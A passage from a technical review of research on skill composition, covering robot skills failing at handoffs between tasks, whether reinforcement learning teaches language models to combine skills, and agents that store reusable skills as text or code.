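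The researchers first tried training on whole sequences. They took a model that had learned single tasks and trained it further on a mixture of single tasks and sequences. The model then received one instruction for the whole sequence.

| Test sequences | Both tasks completed in order |
|---|---|
| Covered in training | 40.0% |
| New, partly overlapping with the training sequences | 15.0% |
| New, with no overlap | 4.4% |
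| All new sequences | 7.7% |

The model seems to have learned particular sequences rather than skills it could recombine. Agents in CompoSuite showed a similar weakness when they had practised an element in only one combination. The model failed more than half the time even on sequences it had practised.

In the main benchmark, models learn 50 single tasks, with no demonstrations of combined tasks. They then attempt 19 new pairs, such as placing a cup on a coaster and then bread in a basket. Each model makes 20 attempts per pair, or 380 in total. A separate program gives the model the first instruction and switches to the second when the first task is done.

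With this arrangement, Zhang and colleagues could supply the correct order of the tasks and the correct moment to switch, so any remaining failures had to come from the model's execution. The table also gives each model's average success on the 50 single tasks, taken from earlier papers.

| Model | Single tasks | Correct order and switching times | Correct order, predicted switching times | One instruction for both tasks |
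|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7% | 19.7% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| FastWAM | 91.9% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Multiplying Motus's success rates on the single tasks would predict about 79% on pairs, four times the 19.7% it achieved with every advantage. Without the exact switching times it achieved 17.4%, a small difference that could be due to chance. Success on single tasks did not predict success on pairs either. FastWAM was the best model on single tasks but succeeded less than a third as often as Motus on pairs.

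Success also depended on which tasks were paired. Motus placed the cup and then the bread in 75% of attempts, not far below the 90% expected from its single-task success rates. It placed the cup and then a fan in only 10%. It never placed the fan after placing a container on a plate, although it succeeded at these tasks 98% and 91% of the time when tested on each separately. With 20 attempts per pair, small differences could be noise, but differences this large are unlikely to be.

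### The start-state gap

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to a start-state gap. In training, each task begins from a standard position, but in a sequence, the second task begins wherever the first ended. The model then has to start from states it has never practised from, with the arm extended, the gripper near another object and some objects moved.

Two other studies describe the same problem. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) tested chains of three frozen robot skills. Each skill succeeded 79% of the time on average when it began from its own starting states. In the worst chains, success fell from 88.5% after the first skill to 34.3% after the second and 7.6% after the third. If the last two skills had kept their usual 79%, the chain would have reached about 55%. These chains are extreme cases, and the average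 relative loss was 45% after one handoff and 51% after two. The researchers returned the arm to its usual position before each skill, so the loss must have come from another change, such as in the positions of the objects.

*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports that robot skills started from carefully chosen states succeeded in 28 of 29 attempts at picking up an object and 7 of 7 at opening a door. The skills became unreliable when they started from the state in which another skill had ended. The researchers expect that more demonstrations of the same kind would not fully close this gap, because they would add practice only in situations the robot already handles well.

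### Broadening the start set

Zhang and colleagues propose a fix that widens the set of states from which each skill works. They take the final parts of successful single-task demonstrations, which show the kinds of arm and object positions that occur when a task ends. For each skill, they keep the states in which its task is still possible and use a simulator to generate new demonstrations from them. The model then trains on equal amounts of old and new demonstrations. Each demonstration still shows a single task, so the model never trains on a combined sequence.

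They ran this repair on π0.5, the weakest model in the main comparison, and compared it with two alternatives. In one, they trained the model from randomly perturbed starting states to test whether any variation would be enough. In the other, they left the model unchanged but returned the arm to its standard position between tasks. All versions received the correct task order and switching times.

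| Version of π0.5 | First task succeeded | Second succeeded after the first | Both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 35% | 7.52% | 2.63% |
| Random perturbation | 34% | 12.50% | 4.21% |
| Arm reset between tasks | 32% | 29.75% | 9.47% |
| Repaired | 46% | 39.88% | 18.16% |

The first column is the last column divided by the middle one. The repaired model completed 69 of 380 attempts, compared with 16 for random perturbation, so the kind of variety in the starting states matters. Resetting the arm recovered part of the loss but could not undo changes to the objects.

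The first column shows that the start-state gap is only part of the problem. The unrepaired model completed the first task in only 35% of attempts, although π0.5 had averaged about 80% on these tasks in earlier tests. No task came before the first one, so a bad handoff cannot be the cause. The extra objects for the second task may interfere with the model's performance. The repair helped with the first task too, but most of its benefit came from improving the handoff. If success on the first task had stayed at 35%, the repaired model would still have completed about 14% of the pairs.

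With the repair, π0.5 came close to the 19.7% that Motus had reached without it. The researchers did not try the repair on Motus, so the result does not show how much the repair can improve scores. Both models' scores remain far below what their single-task scores would predict.

### Training each skill on its predecessor's end states

Engineers can also train each skill from the states in which the previous one ends. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) describes how to do this with reinforcement learning. After training the first skill, the program runs it many times and stores the complete simulator state at the end of each successful run. Training for the second skill starts from states drawn at random from this store, and the process repeats for each later skill.

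This method fits the start set of each skill to the skill before it, but it may also tie the two together. A chest-opening skill trained only on the states in which "fetch the key" ends could fail after a different skill, such as taking the key from another agent. It would then work in the chain but not be separable from the task in which the agent learned it. Covering every order directly would also take a lot of training, since 50 skills form 2,450 ordered pairs. RoboCombine avoids this by pooling the end states of many tasks instead of preparing for particular pairs.

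### Results on a physical robot

Zhang and colleagues also trained π0.5 on 16 single tasks with a real two-armed robot and tested it on 13 sequences of two to five steps. The tasks involved opening a drawer, moving a toy fruit or a cube, and pressing buttons. They scored progress through each sequence from 0 to 1 instead of counting complete successes.

The model averaged 0.67 when it received one instruction at a time and a program judged when to switch. A model trained on whole sequences averaged 0.35. On sequences that had no overlap with its training, the whole-sequence model scored about 0.05, while the model given separate instructions scored 0.77. With correct switching times, the model given separate instructions averaged 0.75, and the repair raised this to 0.80.

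Partial credit accounts for some of the gap between these scores and the much lower simulated ones. In a two-step sequence, a robot that completes the first step and switches to the second scores 0.7, even if it never completes the second. The improvement from 0.75 to 0.80 is based on only five attempts per sequence. The repair raised the score on eight sequences, made no difference on four and lowered it on one.

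### How early failures hide later skills

In longer chains, a skill may work well without visibly affecting the result. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes a system that tried to improve its robot skills over 123 rounds. One task, fetching condiments from a fridge, took about fifteen steps.

If each of fifteen steps succeeds 90% of the time from the state the previous step left, the whole task succeeds in about 21% of attempts. Making the last step perfect would raise this only to 23%. The improvement would also be hard to detect, because only about 23 of every 100 attempts would reach the last step. There would therefore be few failures of later skills to learn from, and few attempts in which to compare a better version of a skill with a worse one.

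In tests of a new grasping skill, the robot usually failed to locate or reach the object, so the grasp never ran. One change to the grasping skill repeatedly beat the old version in direct comparisons, but the robot still did not complete the task once in the next five rounds. The step where a chain of skills fails may also not be the cause of the failure, since a poor approach to an object can lead to a failed grasp. To find out whether a sub-skill has carried over to a new chain, researchers therefore have to test it from the states that earlier steps produce, and separately count the attempts that never reach it.

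## Whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to combine skills

Like a robot that runs skills in sequence, a language model that works through a problem in steps starts each step from whatever the earlier steps produced. The model's steps are easier to study because it writes them down. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether reinforcement learning makes language models better at combining skills they already have. Some report large gains and others almost none, and most of the difference comes from which tasks earned a reward. The models tested are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion weights, so the results concern what this kind of training does, not how capable the strongest models are.

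### Learning from checkable answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. Training typically uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning.

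The studies described here all use the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. The program scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward, which replaces a critic's estimate, and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

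If all eight of a model's answers to a problem are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 12,000 mathematics problems. The share it solved in every attempt rose from near zero to about 75%, leaving only about 3,000 problems still useful for training.

### New procedures or likelier ones

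A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, so if its scores then improve, it may have learned a new procedure or may only be using an old one more often. Researchers try to tell these apart using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the sceptical argument, which they attribute to a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues. According to this argument, the gap in pass@k between the models before and after reinforcement learning shrinks as k grows, so the original model could apparently find the same answers with enough attempts.

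*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compares supervised training alone with reinforcement learning after a supervised warm-up. Its four benchmarks test new combinations of familiar words and phrases, such as translating "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of moves. Reinforcement learning did better, but usually by only one to three percentage points. One model gained most on commands longer than those in training, where its accuracy rose from 11.9% to 18.5%, or to 23.4% with a more detailed reward. Most of the improvement was in the model's first answer, and the two kinds of training gave comparable results when more answers to each question were counted.

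Yuan and colleagues reply that the gap shrinks because the tests contain many problems that the model could already solve before reinforcement learning. On harder problems, they found that the gap grows with k. But a growing gap does not settle the question either, because the gap can also grow when training only makes an already possible success more likely. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts before training and once in 1,000 after it. The gap at k = 1 is less than a tenth of a percentage point. At k = 1,024, the chance of at least one success is about 10% before training and 64% after, a gap of 54 points.

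A language model assigns almost any text some tiny probability, so measured by probability, a new procedure differs only in degree from one that has become likelier. Testing the model on held-out combinations of skills is more informative. This is difficult with ordinary mathematics or programming, because nobody knows which combinations appeared in the model's training text. Researchers therefore invent tasks with known parts. An atomic task uses one skill once, and a composed task uses skills several times, with later uses depending on the results of earlier ones.

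### Twenty-five string functions

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names so that a model couldn't guess what they did. For example, func_16 turns "aab" into "ab" by removing adjacent duplicates, and func_15 turns "ab" into "«a»«b»" by putting marks around each letter. The composed task func_15(func_16("aab")) therefore has the answer "«a»«b»".

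Training had two stages. First, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, worked out answers using the definition of each function. The researchers kept the correct solutions, removed the definitions and trained the model to reproduce the solutions, so that it had to remember what each function did. They then divided the functions into two sets. In the second stage, the model practised on functions from one set, and the researchers tested it on compositions from the other. The model knew the test functions individually but had never practised composing them with anything.

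The table compares three versions of the second stage. The supervised version trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions, a method called rejection fine-tuning.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

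Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1% to about 15%. The model trained on single functions got about 90% of them right, so it would have got about 81% of pairs right if combining functions caused no extra errors. Its actual accuracy on pairs was less than a third of that, so its main problem was combining the functions.

The researchers had another language model classify the errors on problems with three functions. In the models without reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the responses ignored the composition, for example by analysing only one function, and more than a third misread the order of the functions. With that training, no response ignored the composition, and the most common error was getting a single function wrong. The model had learned to work through nested functions from the inside out, whichever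 functions they were.

Learning to combine string functions also helped on a different task, the game *Countdown*, in which the player combines a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Yuan and colleagues taught some models the basic skills of the game by supervised training, then used reinforcement learning only on strings. A model with the basic skills and no reinforcement learning solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model that had practised pairs but had not learned the basic skills of *Countdown* failed completely.

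The comparison between 20% and 35% isolates the effect of practising compositions, but it doesn't show exactly what carried over. The model may have gained a general ability to combine steps, or only a tendency to keep working until every part of a problem is done, which would help in both tasks.

### Held-out patterns in Countdown

A model that goes from combining two functions to combining four may just repeat a familiar procedure more often. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separated the ability to handle longer problems from the ability to solve problems of the same length in a new way. They drew each *Countdown* solution as a tree in which every branching point is an operation. For example, 9 / 3 + 1 has the pattern A/B + C, and every solution with that pattern has the same tree.

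Park and colleagues also corrected a bias in the usual way of generating puzzles. A program that builds random expressions can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one, so simple sums dominate and a model can score well without learning the rarer patterns. To avoid this, they chose the pattern first and then found numbers to fit it.

The models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion weights, trained on puzzles with three and four numbers. They then solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six. A puzzle counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. This measure is lenient because a model with a 3.5% chance of solving each puzzle on any one attempt would score about 68%. The models produced most of the five-number patterns early in training but took much longer to use them reliably.

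To test new combinations, the researchers removed A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern built from it. The smallest model learned to produce the missing patterns anyway, first with three numbers and then with four. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already write expressions with these patterns, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. The model therefore mainly learned when to use a pattern, which is between inventing a procedure and repeating an old one.

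Accuracy depended on how the parts were arranged as well as how many there were. When the last operation was a division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time with two numbers on each side, 77% with three numbers on the left, and 61% with three on the right. The largest model's accuracy varied much less, at 91%, 83% and 80%. Park and colleagues suggest that expressions with the complicated part on the right are hard because the model has to write "A /" before it has worked out what to divide by.

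### Steps that merge into macros

The string-function and *Countdown* experiments both start from a model whose earlier training data is unknown. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this by training a small model from scratch on data they had generated themselves. Each training sequence was a chain of rewriting steps, with each step starting from the result of the previous one. If the rules included b → dff, for example, a step could expand b into dff or contract dff back into b.

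In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to contract a string to a single target symbol. Its reward depended only on the final symbol and the format of its output, so an invalid step in the middle did not reduce the reward. The researchers also limited the output to 256 tokens. Only the easiest problems could be solved one step at a time within this limit, so the model needed shortcuts to solve the others.

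Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 16 problems in each of the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts per problem. If it had had a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would have been expected to solve about ten of the 16 in each group. After training, it solved problems in these groups with only 16 attempts.

The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they could see how the model did this. It first got better at using single rules, and later began to merge steps. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model could contract bae directly to a, a step that appeared nowhere in its earlier data. Abdulsalam and colleagues call a merged step like this a macro. The number of macros began to increase after about 5,000 rounds of training, and macros outnumbered single steps by round 12,500. By the end, most of the macros in the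 model's solutions were ones it had used before.

Rejection fine-tuning improved scores faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most broke the rules. The researchers attribute the difference to how rejection fine-tuning and GRPO treat failed attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and imitates both successes, so it teaches the model the invalid shortcut. GRPO compares successes with failures, and it makes the shortcut less likely because the shortcut appears in half of the successes but 83% of the failures. It makes a valid macro that appears in both successes and one failure more likely.

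These macros meet the conditions for a reusable sub-skill better than most of what researchers have found inside game and robot agents. The steps are visible in the output, the model uses the same macro in different problems, and single steps alone cannot solve the harder problems within the limit. However, each macro in this experiment is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised a list of useful replacements.

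Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They used invented names for the logic gates and taught the model to remove one gate at a time. At four levels of difficulty beyond the output limit, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits after reinforcement learning, and every solution used at least one valid macro. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved such circuits even in 1,024 attempts. In all 42 test circuits, it correctly applied two kinds of macro that training had required, with different variables each time. In seven of nine circuits, it used a third kind that training had never required. This third kind is similar in structure to the other two, so using it was a modest extension of what the model had learned.

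### Two mathematical skills trained separately

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the clearest negative result in mathematics in *OMEGA*. They wrote programs that generate 40 types of problem, each requiring a particular method. For each test of composition, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights, on two types of problem and then tested it on problems that needed both methods. Training included no combined problems.

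The model usually learned the separate problem types well, often reaching more than 69% accuracy. On problems about rotating polygons, its accuracy rose nearly 70 points from 13%. Accuracy on combined problems usually changed little, rising about six points in most cases and not at all on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. The two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one skill in a pair with a related one shrank the gain considerably, and replacing both often removed or reversed it.

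Sun and colleagues chose combined problems that cannot be solved by applying one skill and then the other. This makes the test harder than nested string functions, and some problems may need knowledge that neither skill provides. In one example, they train the model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the real roots of a polynomial. They then ask it for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. Because x² + 1 has no real roots, a model that compared the two polynomials' real roots would find none in common and get the wrong answer. Failure on such problems therefore does not show that the model couldn't combine the two skills it had practised.

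### From single operations to sequences

Tasks in which the parts clearly add up to the whole give a fairer test. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used operations on data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. In an atomic task, the model inserts one item into a list or deletes one. In a composed task, it carries out a sequence of such operations and reports the final list. They drew each task as a graph in which an arrow from one operation to another means that the second needs the result of the first, and distinguished three levels of composition:

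| Level | Structure | Example | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | a chain of one skill | repeated insertions | staying correct over many steps |
| II | a chain of several skills | insertions mixed with deletions | switching between skills |
| III | branches that merge | building a tree from two halves | recalling results from earlier branches |

One experiment compared two copies of a model, one trained on atomic tasks and the other on composed tasks, for the same number of training steps. Both copies trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on lengths up to 30. Atomic training improved accuracy on composed tasks only slightly at level I and little or not at all at level II. At level III, the atomic-trained copy's accuracy on composed tasks quickly fell to near zero as the problems got longer. Composed training improved accuracy on composed tasks at all three levels,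 though accuracy at level III also dropped sharply with length. It also maintained or improved accuracy on atomic tasks. Two other model families showed the same asymmetry at level II.

Three features of the design may exaggerate the asymmetry. Composed training gave models more practice in the same number of steps, because a composed problem of length 8 contains eight operations and an atomic problem only one. At level III, every model was already close to perfect on the atomic tasks. A model learns nothing through GRPO from problems it always solves, so atomic training had little chance to change the models there. Training also lasted only 30 steps, and longer training could have changed the result.

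He and colleagues also ran a small test on tool use, in which the model has to turn a request into calls to software functions. Training on requests that needed one call did not help much with requests that needed several, whereas training on requests that needed several helped with both. However, many of the requests that needed several calls only repeat the same function in independent calls, such as looking up the weather in several cities. The result may therefore show only that the model had not practised writing more than one call.

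### Why transfer works better in one direction

He and colleagues give a mathematical account of the asymmetry. Let ε be the model's error rate on atomic tasks and T the number of steps in a composed task. They prove that

probability of failing the composed task ≤ C × ε

where C measures how well atomic practice covers the situations that arise in composed tasks. To calculate C, one takes each situation, divides its expected number of occurrences per composed task by its share of the atomic practice, and keeps the largest result.

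Suppose a composed task has ten steps and the atomic error rate is 2%. If atomic practice contains every situation in the same proportion as the composed tasks do, C is 10 and the model fails at most 20% of the time. The factor of 10 reflects error compounding, which also lowers the success rate of chained robot skills. If one situation instead makes up a tenth of the steps in composed tasks but only a hundredth of the atomic practice, C is 10 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 100, and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A model that always failed in this situation and nowhere else would have an atomic error rate of only 1%, but it would meet the situation once per composed task on average. He and colleagues call this coverage shift, and it resembles the start-state gap in robot skills.

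Tasks with branches add a further problem because the model can sometimes choose among several next steps. Atomic tasks never present such a choice, so even a perfect score on them doesn't guarantee that the model will choose well.

Transfer from composed tasks to atomic tasks is easier because the first step of a composed task is itself an atomic task. If an error at that step always ruins the final answer, a model that rarely fails composed tasks must rarely fail at the first step. But a first-step error doesn't always ruin the answer, since a model could insert a wrong number into a list and later delete it. The argument shows that training on atomic tasks can fail to transfer to composed ones, but because it is about worst cases, it can't be used to predict how often this will happen.

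Training on combined problems also helps with ordinary mathematics. Xu and colleagues joined existing problems in pairs by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. For example, if the first answer was 7 and the second problem contained the number 1, they called the answer X, replaced the 1 with Y and added that Y is 6 less than X. They trained models on these pairs and tested them on ordinary problems from four difficult mathematics benchmarks. With the same number of training problems, a model with four billion weights averaged 18.8% after training on pairs and 16.6% after training on the original problems. With many more pairs, the average was 20.2%. A schedule that moved from single problems to pairs and then triples reached 26.3%. A model with 30 billion weights improved from 15.5% to 30.1% with the same number of problems.

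The pairs may have helped because they were harder rather than because they combined problems. The researchers made them to replace problems that the models had started solving every time. In one test of another model, joining problems cut the share it always solved from 81.5% to 41.4%.

Xu and colleagues also report a case in which training on ordinary problems helped with composed ones. The trained model scored 2.3 points higher than its predecessor on single problems and 6.6 points higher on pairs. If solving a pair requires solving both problems and the success rates multiply, a 2.3-point gain on single problems should produce at most about 4.5 points on pairs. Most of the improvement on pairs could therefore come from better performance on single problems, with perhaps two points left for better combination. This model had already had extensive training in mathematical reasoning, so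 it probably knew how to carry a result from one step to the next.

### When the model has never seen a combination

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied what the model has to know before reinforcement learning begins. Their tasks use arithmetic modulo 11, where 0 follows 10, and each number has an invented name. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a series of operations to a given number. In an inversion problem, it gets the result and has to find the starting number.

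In one experiment, versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights first received supervised training in working forwards, which suits evaluation, working backwards, which suits inversion, or both. They then received reinforcement learning on longer problems. The model that knew only the forward method never discovered the backward one. It got 10.7% of the longer inversion problems right before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after it, while random guessing among the eleven possible answers would give about 9%. The model that knew both methods, but had learned to choose between them at random, improved from 47.0% to 95.7% overall. It learned to match the method to the problem and also got better at carrying out each method.

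Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested composition with problems in several parts, where the answer to each part appears in the next. They used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Accuracy improved substantially when the supervised training had included two-part problems, but not at all when it had included only separate problems, even though the model had all the individual skills. They conclude that reinforcement learning extends an ability to compose but does not create one, and they note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

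### What each experiment rewarded

The results look much less contradictory when each is set beside what the model had learned before and which tasks earned a reward.

| Study | Learned beforehand | Rewarded | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | single functions | single functions | new compositions | almost no gain |
| Sun and colleagues | general pretraining | two skills separately | problems that fuse them | little gain |
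| He and colleagues | general pretraining | single operations | sequences | little gain |
| Yuan and colleagues | single functions | pairs of functions | new and longer compositions | large gain |
| Park and colleagues | general pretraining | expressions with three or four numbers | new patterns, more numbers | large gain |
| He and colleagues | general pretraining | sequences | longer sequences, single operations | gain on both |
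| Abdulsalam and colleagues | chains of single steps | whole chains | harder chains | large gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | separate problems | chains of three to five parts | the same kind of chain | no gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | separate problems and chains of two | chains of three to five parts | the same kind of chain | large gain |

In the first three rows, training rewarded only the separate skills, and the models' ability to combine them hardly improved. Yuan and colleagues suggest this kind of reward as an explanation for the *OMEGA* result, and their own model failed in the same way when trained on single functions. Such training does not reward carrying a result from one skill to the next, because no problem requires it. Xu and colleagues' results on ordinary mathematics suggest that this matters less if the model can already combine steps well.

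In the other six rows, the models were rewarded on composed tasks, and all improved except the model of Krishnamurthy and colleagues that had learned only separate problems. Rewarding composed tasks therefore seems to be necessary in most of these settings, but it is not always sufficient.

### The disagreement that remains

Yuan et al. and Krishnamurthy et al. each started with a model that had learned the individual skills separately, then rewarded only correct answers to tasks that combined them. Only one of the two models learned to combine the skills. At least three differences between the studies could explain this.

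Yuan and colleagues first rewarded their model on problems that combined two functions, which it already solved in some attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of three to five parts. If a model almost never solves such a problem by composing the parts, GRPO has almost no good examples to reinforce.

The string answers were also harder to guess than the arithmetic ones. A model almost never produces the right string by luck, so a rewarded solution to a string problem almost always combined the functions. The arithmetic problems had eleven possible answers, so a model that ignores the composition and guesses will be right about once in eleven attempts. GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess, and this may outweigh the reinforcement of the rare solutions with correct reasoning.

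The last difference is pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B is about five times as large as Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model, and it has probably read a great deal of computer code, where nested functions are common. Yuan and colleagues may have revived an ability to compose that the model already had, as Abdulsalam and colleagues point out. Their own results offer some evidence that earlier practice matters. They varied how often contractions came in a row in their small model's training data. When few did, the model never reliably developed macros. A control model that saw about as many contractions as a successful one, but fewer in a row, did hardly any better. However, these experiments concern the merging of steps, and all the models had seen steps in sequence, so they do not show what would happen without any earlier composition.

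Training small models from scratch on string functions could separate the explanations. Before reinforcement learning, some models would see only single functions, and others would also see pairs. Within each group, some would then start reinforcement learning on pairs and others on chains of three to five. The researchers would record each model's success rate before reinforcement learning and test all the models on functions that had never appeared in a composed task. If models that had seen only single functions learned from pairs but not from longer chains, the first rewarded tasks in the arithmetic experiment were probably too hard. If those models sometimes solved pairs by composing functions but did not improve with practice, earlier exposure to composition would seem to be a separate requirement.

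A smaller version needs only one more run of the arithmetic experiment. The model would learn separate problems in supervised training, as before. But reinforcement learning would begin with two-part problems and move on to longer ones only after accuracy on two-part problems had risen well above the 9% that guessing gives.

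## Skills written down as text or code

Reinforcement learning stores what a language model has learned in its weights, where researchers can only infer a skill from behaviour. An agent can also write a skill down and reuse it without changing its weights. After a task, the model turns the record of its attempt into a note or a short program, which the agent saves in a library. When a later task looks similar, the agent's software copies the saved item into the model's prompt.

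Writing a skill down as text or code makes the causal condition for reuse much easier to test. Researchers can delete the skill and rerun the task. They can also read it, edit it or give it to a different agent.

### Whole tasks and subtasks

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a task one skill should cover. In one example, an agent must order all the weightlifting benches in an online shopping cart. A skill made from the whole task covers everything from sorting the cart to paying, and the program version kept "weightlifting bench" as its default search term. Skills made from the subtasks are more general: one logs in and fetches the cart, another removes items that don't match a keyword, and a third places an order with a valid card.

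The study also compared two skill formats. A text skill lists the steps and warns about quirks of the software, while a code skill is a Python function. Of the two agents tested, one worked through each task in a single run and saved one skill at the end. The other used a planner that proposed one subtask at a time, and the agent saved a skill after each subtask. Both agents used the same instructions for writing skills and retrieved up to five at a time, choosing those whose descriptions best matched the task or subtask.

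The researchers ran 11 models on 417 tasks with simulated apps (AppWorld), 300 office tasks (OfficeBench) and 92 data-analysis tasks (KramaBench). The table shows the average success rate in per cent.

| Benchmark | Whole tasks, no skills | Text | Code | Subtasks, no skills | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 10.4 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| OfficeBench | 27.0 | 25.3 | 19.6 | 26.3 | 29.7 | 27.7 |
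| KramaBench | 29.0 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 33.7 | 31.9 |
| Average | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

On average, whole-task skills lowered success by 1.2 points as text and 4.1 as code. Subtask skills raised it slightly, by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 as code. Splitting tasks into subtasks without a library added 2.7 points, more than the library added afterwards. All four skill effects seem stable in direction, because they kept the same sign when the researchers reran four of the models with the tasks in a different order.

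The worst failure came from whole-task code skills, which cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the AppWorld tasks from 27.3% to 1.0%. In 69% of the tasks it stopped within two steps, because it called a stored function once and treated the job as finished. Whole-task skills did help some weak agents. Text skills, for example, raised Qwen3-235B's success rate on AppWorld from 7.4% to 18.0%.

To check that the skills, not the planner, caused the difference, Feng and colleagues gave the subtask library to the agent that works on whole tasks. They tested two models, and the agent retrieved about as many skills as before. It scored higher with the subtask library than with its own whole-task library on all three benchmarks, by 9.9 points on average. Compared with having no skills, though, it improved clearly only on AppWorld, by 12.4 points. On the other two benchmarks, the subtask skills only made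 up for the harm done by the whole-task skills.

About three quarters of the stored skills came from tasks the agent had failed, which may have kept the gains low. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the source material for skills on a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59% of the time without skills, 75% with skills written from five successful attempts, and 52% with skills written from five failed ones.

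### Predicting which skills will help

Feng and colleagues propose a score that estimates how useful a skill will be before any agent tries it. A separate model turns the skill and each task instruction into lists of numbers, and how close two lists are measures how similar the texts are.

Specificity compares the skill with the task it most resembles. It is the probability that the skill is at least as close to that task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance spreads over all N tasks. If cⱼ is the similarity to task j, the share of relevance that falls on that task is

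pⱼ = e^(cⱼ/0.1) / (sum of e^(c/0.1) over all tasks)

and

abstractness = e^H / N, where H = −(sum of pⱼ ln pⱼ)

The quantity e^H works as an effective number of tasks. It is N if all tasks have equal shares and close to 1 if one task has nearly the whole total. The utility score is specificity times abstractness.

Suppose there are four tasks, and the similarities between the six pairs are 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. Three skills would then score as follows.

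| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the weightlifting benches | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Log in to an app | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Finish the task | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The weightlifting skill fits one task very well and the others hardly at all, while "Finish the task" is so general that it fits them all equally.

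Subtask skills mostly scored higher than whole-task skills, and text scored higher than code. The researchers also sorted tasks into ten groups by the average utility of the skills the agent retrieved. From the lowest group to the highest, success rose from 14.0% to 24.5% for the whole-task agent and from 22.8% to 31.0% for the subtask agent. If the groups mix the three benchmarks, part of this rise may come from KramaBench, where both utility and success were higher than on AppWorld.

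A better test splits one library at its median score and gives the agent only one half. The high-scoring half won in all six comparisons. It led by 1.4 to 5.2 points for whole-task libraries and by 0.9 to 2.5 points for subtask libraries, so the score is mainly useful for identifying bad whole-task skills. The score also uses only the skill's description, so a skill with a good description and wrong instructions would score as well as one with the same description and correct instructions.

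### Robots that keep a library

In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested written skills on robot arms with a system called RoboSkill. A general-purpose model controls the arm by writing code that reads the sensors and moves the gripper. After a task, the model reviews its records and writes a package with advice, working code and notes on failed attempts. For a new task, it reads short descriptions of the stored packages and chooses up to three.

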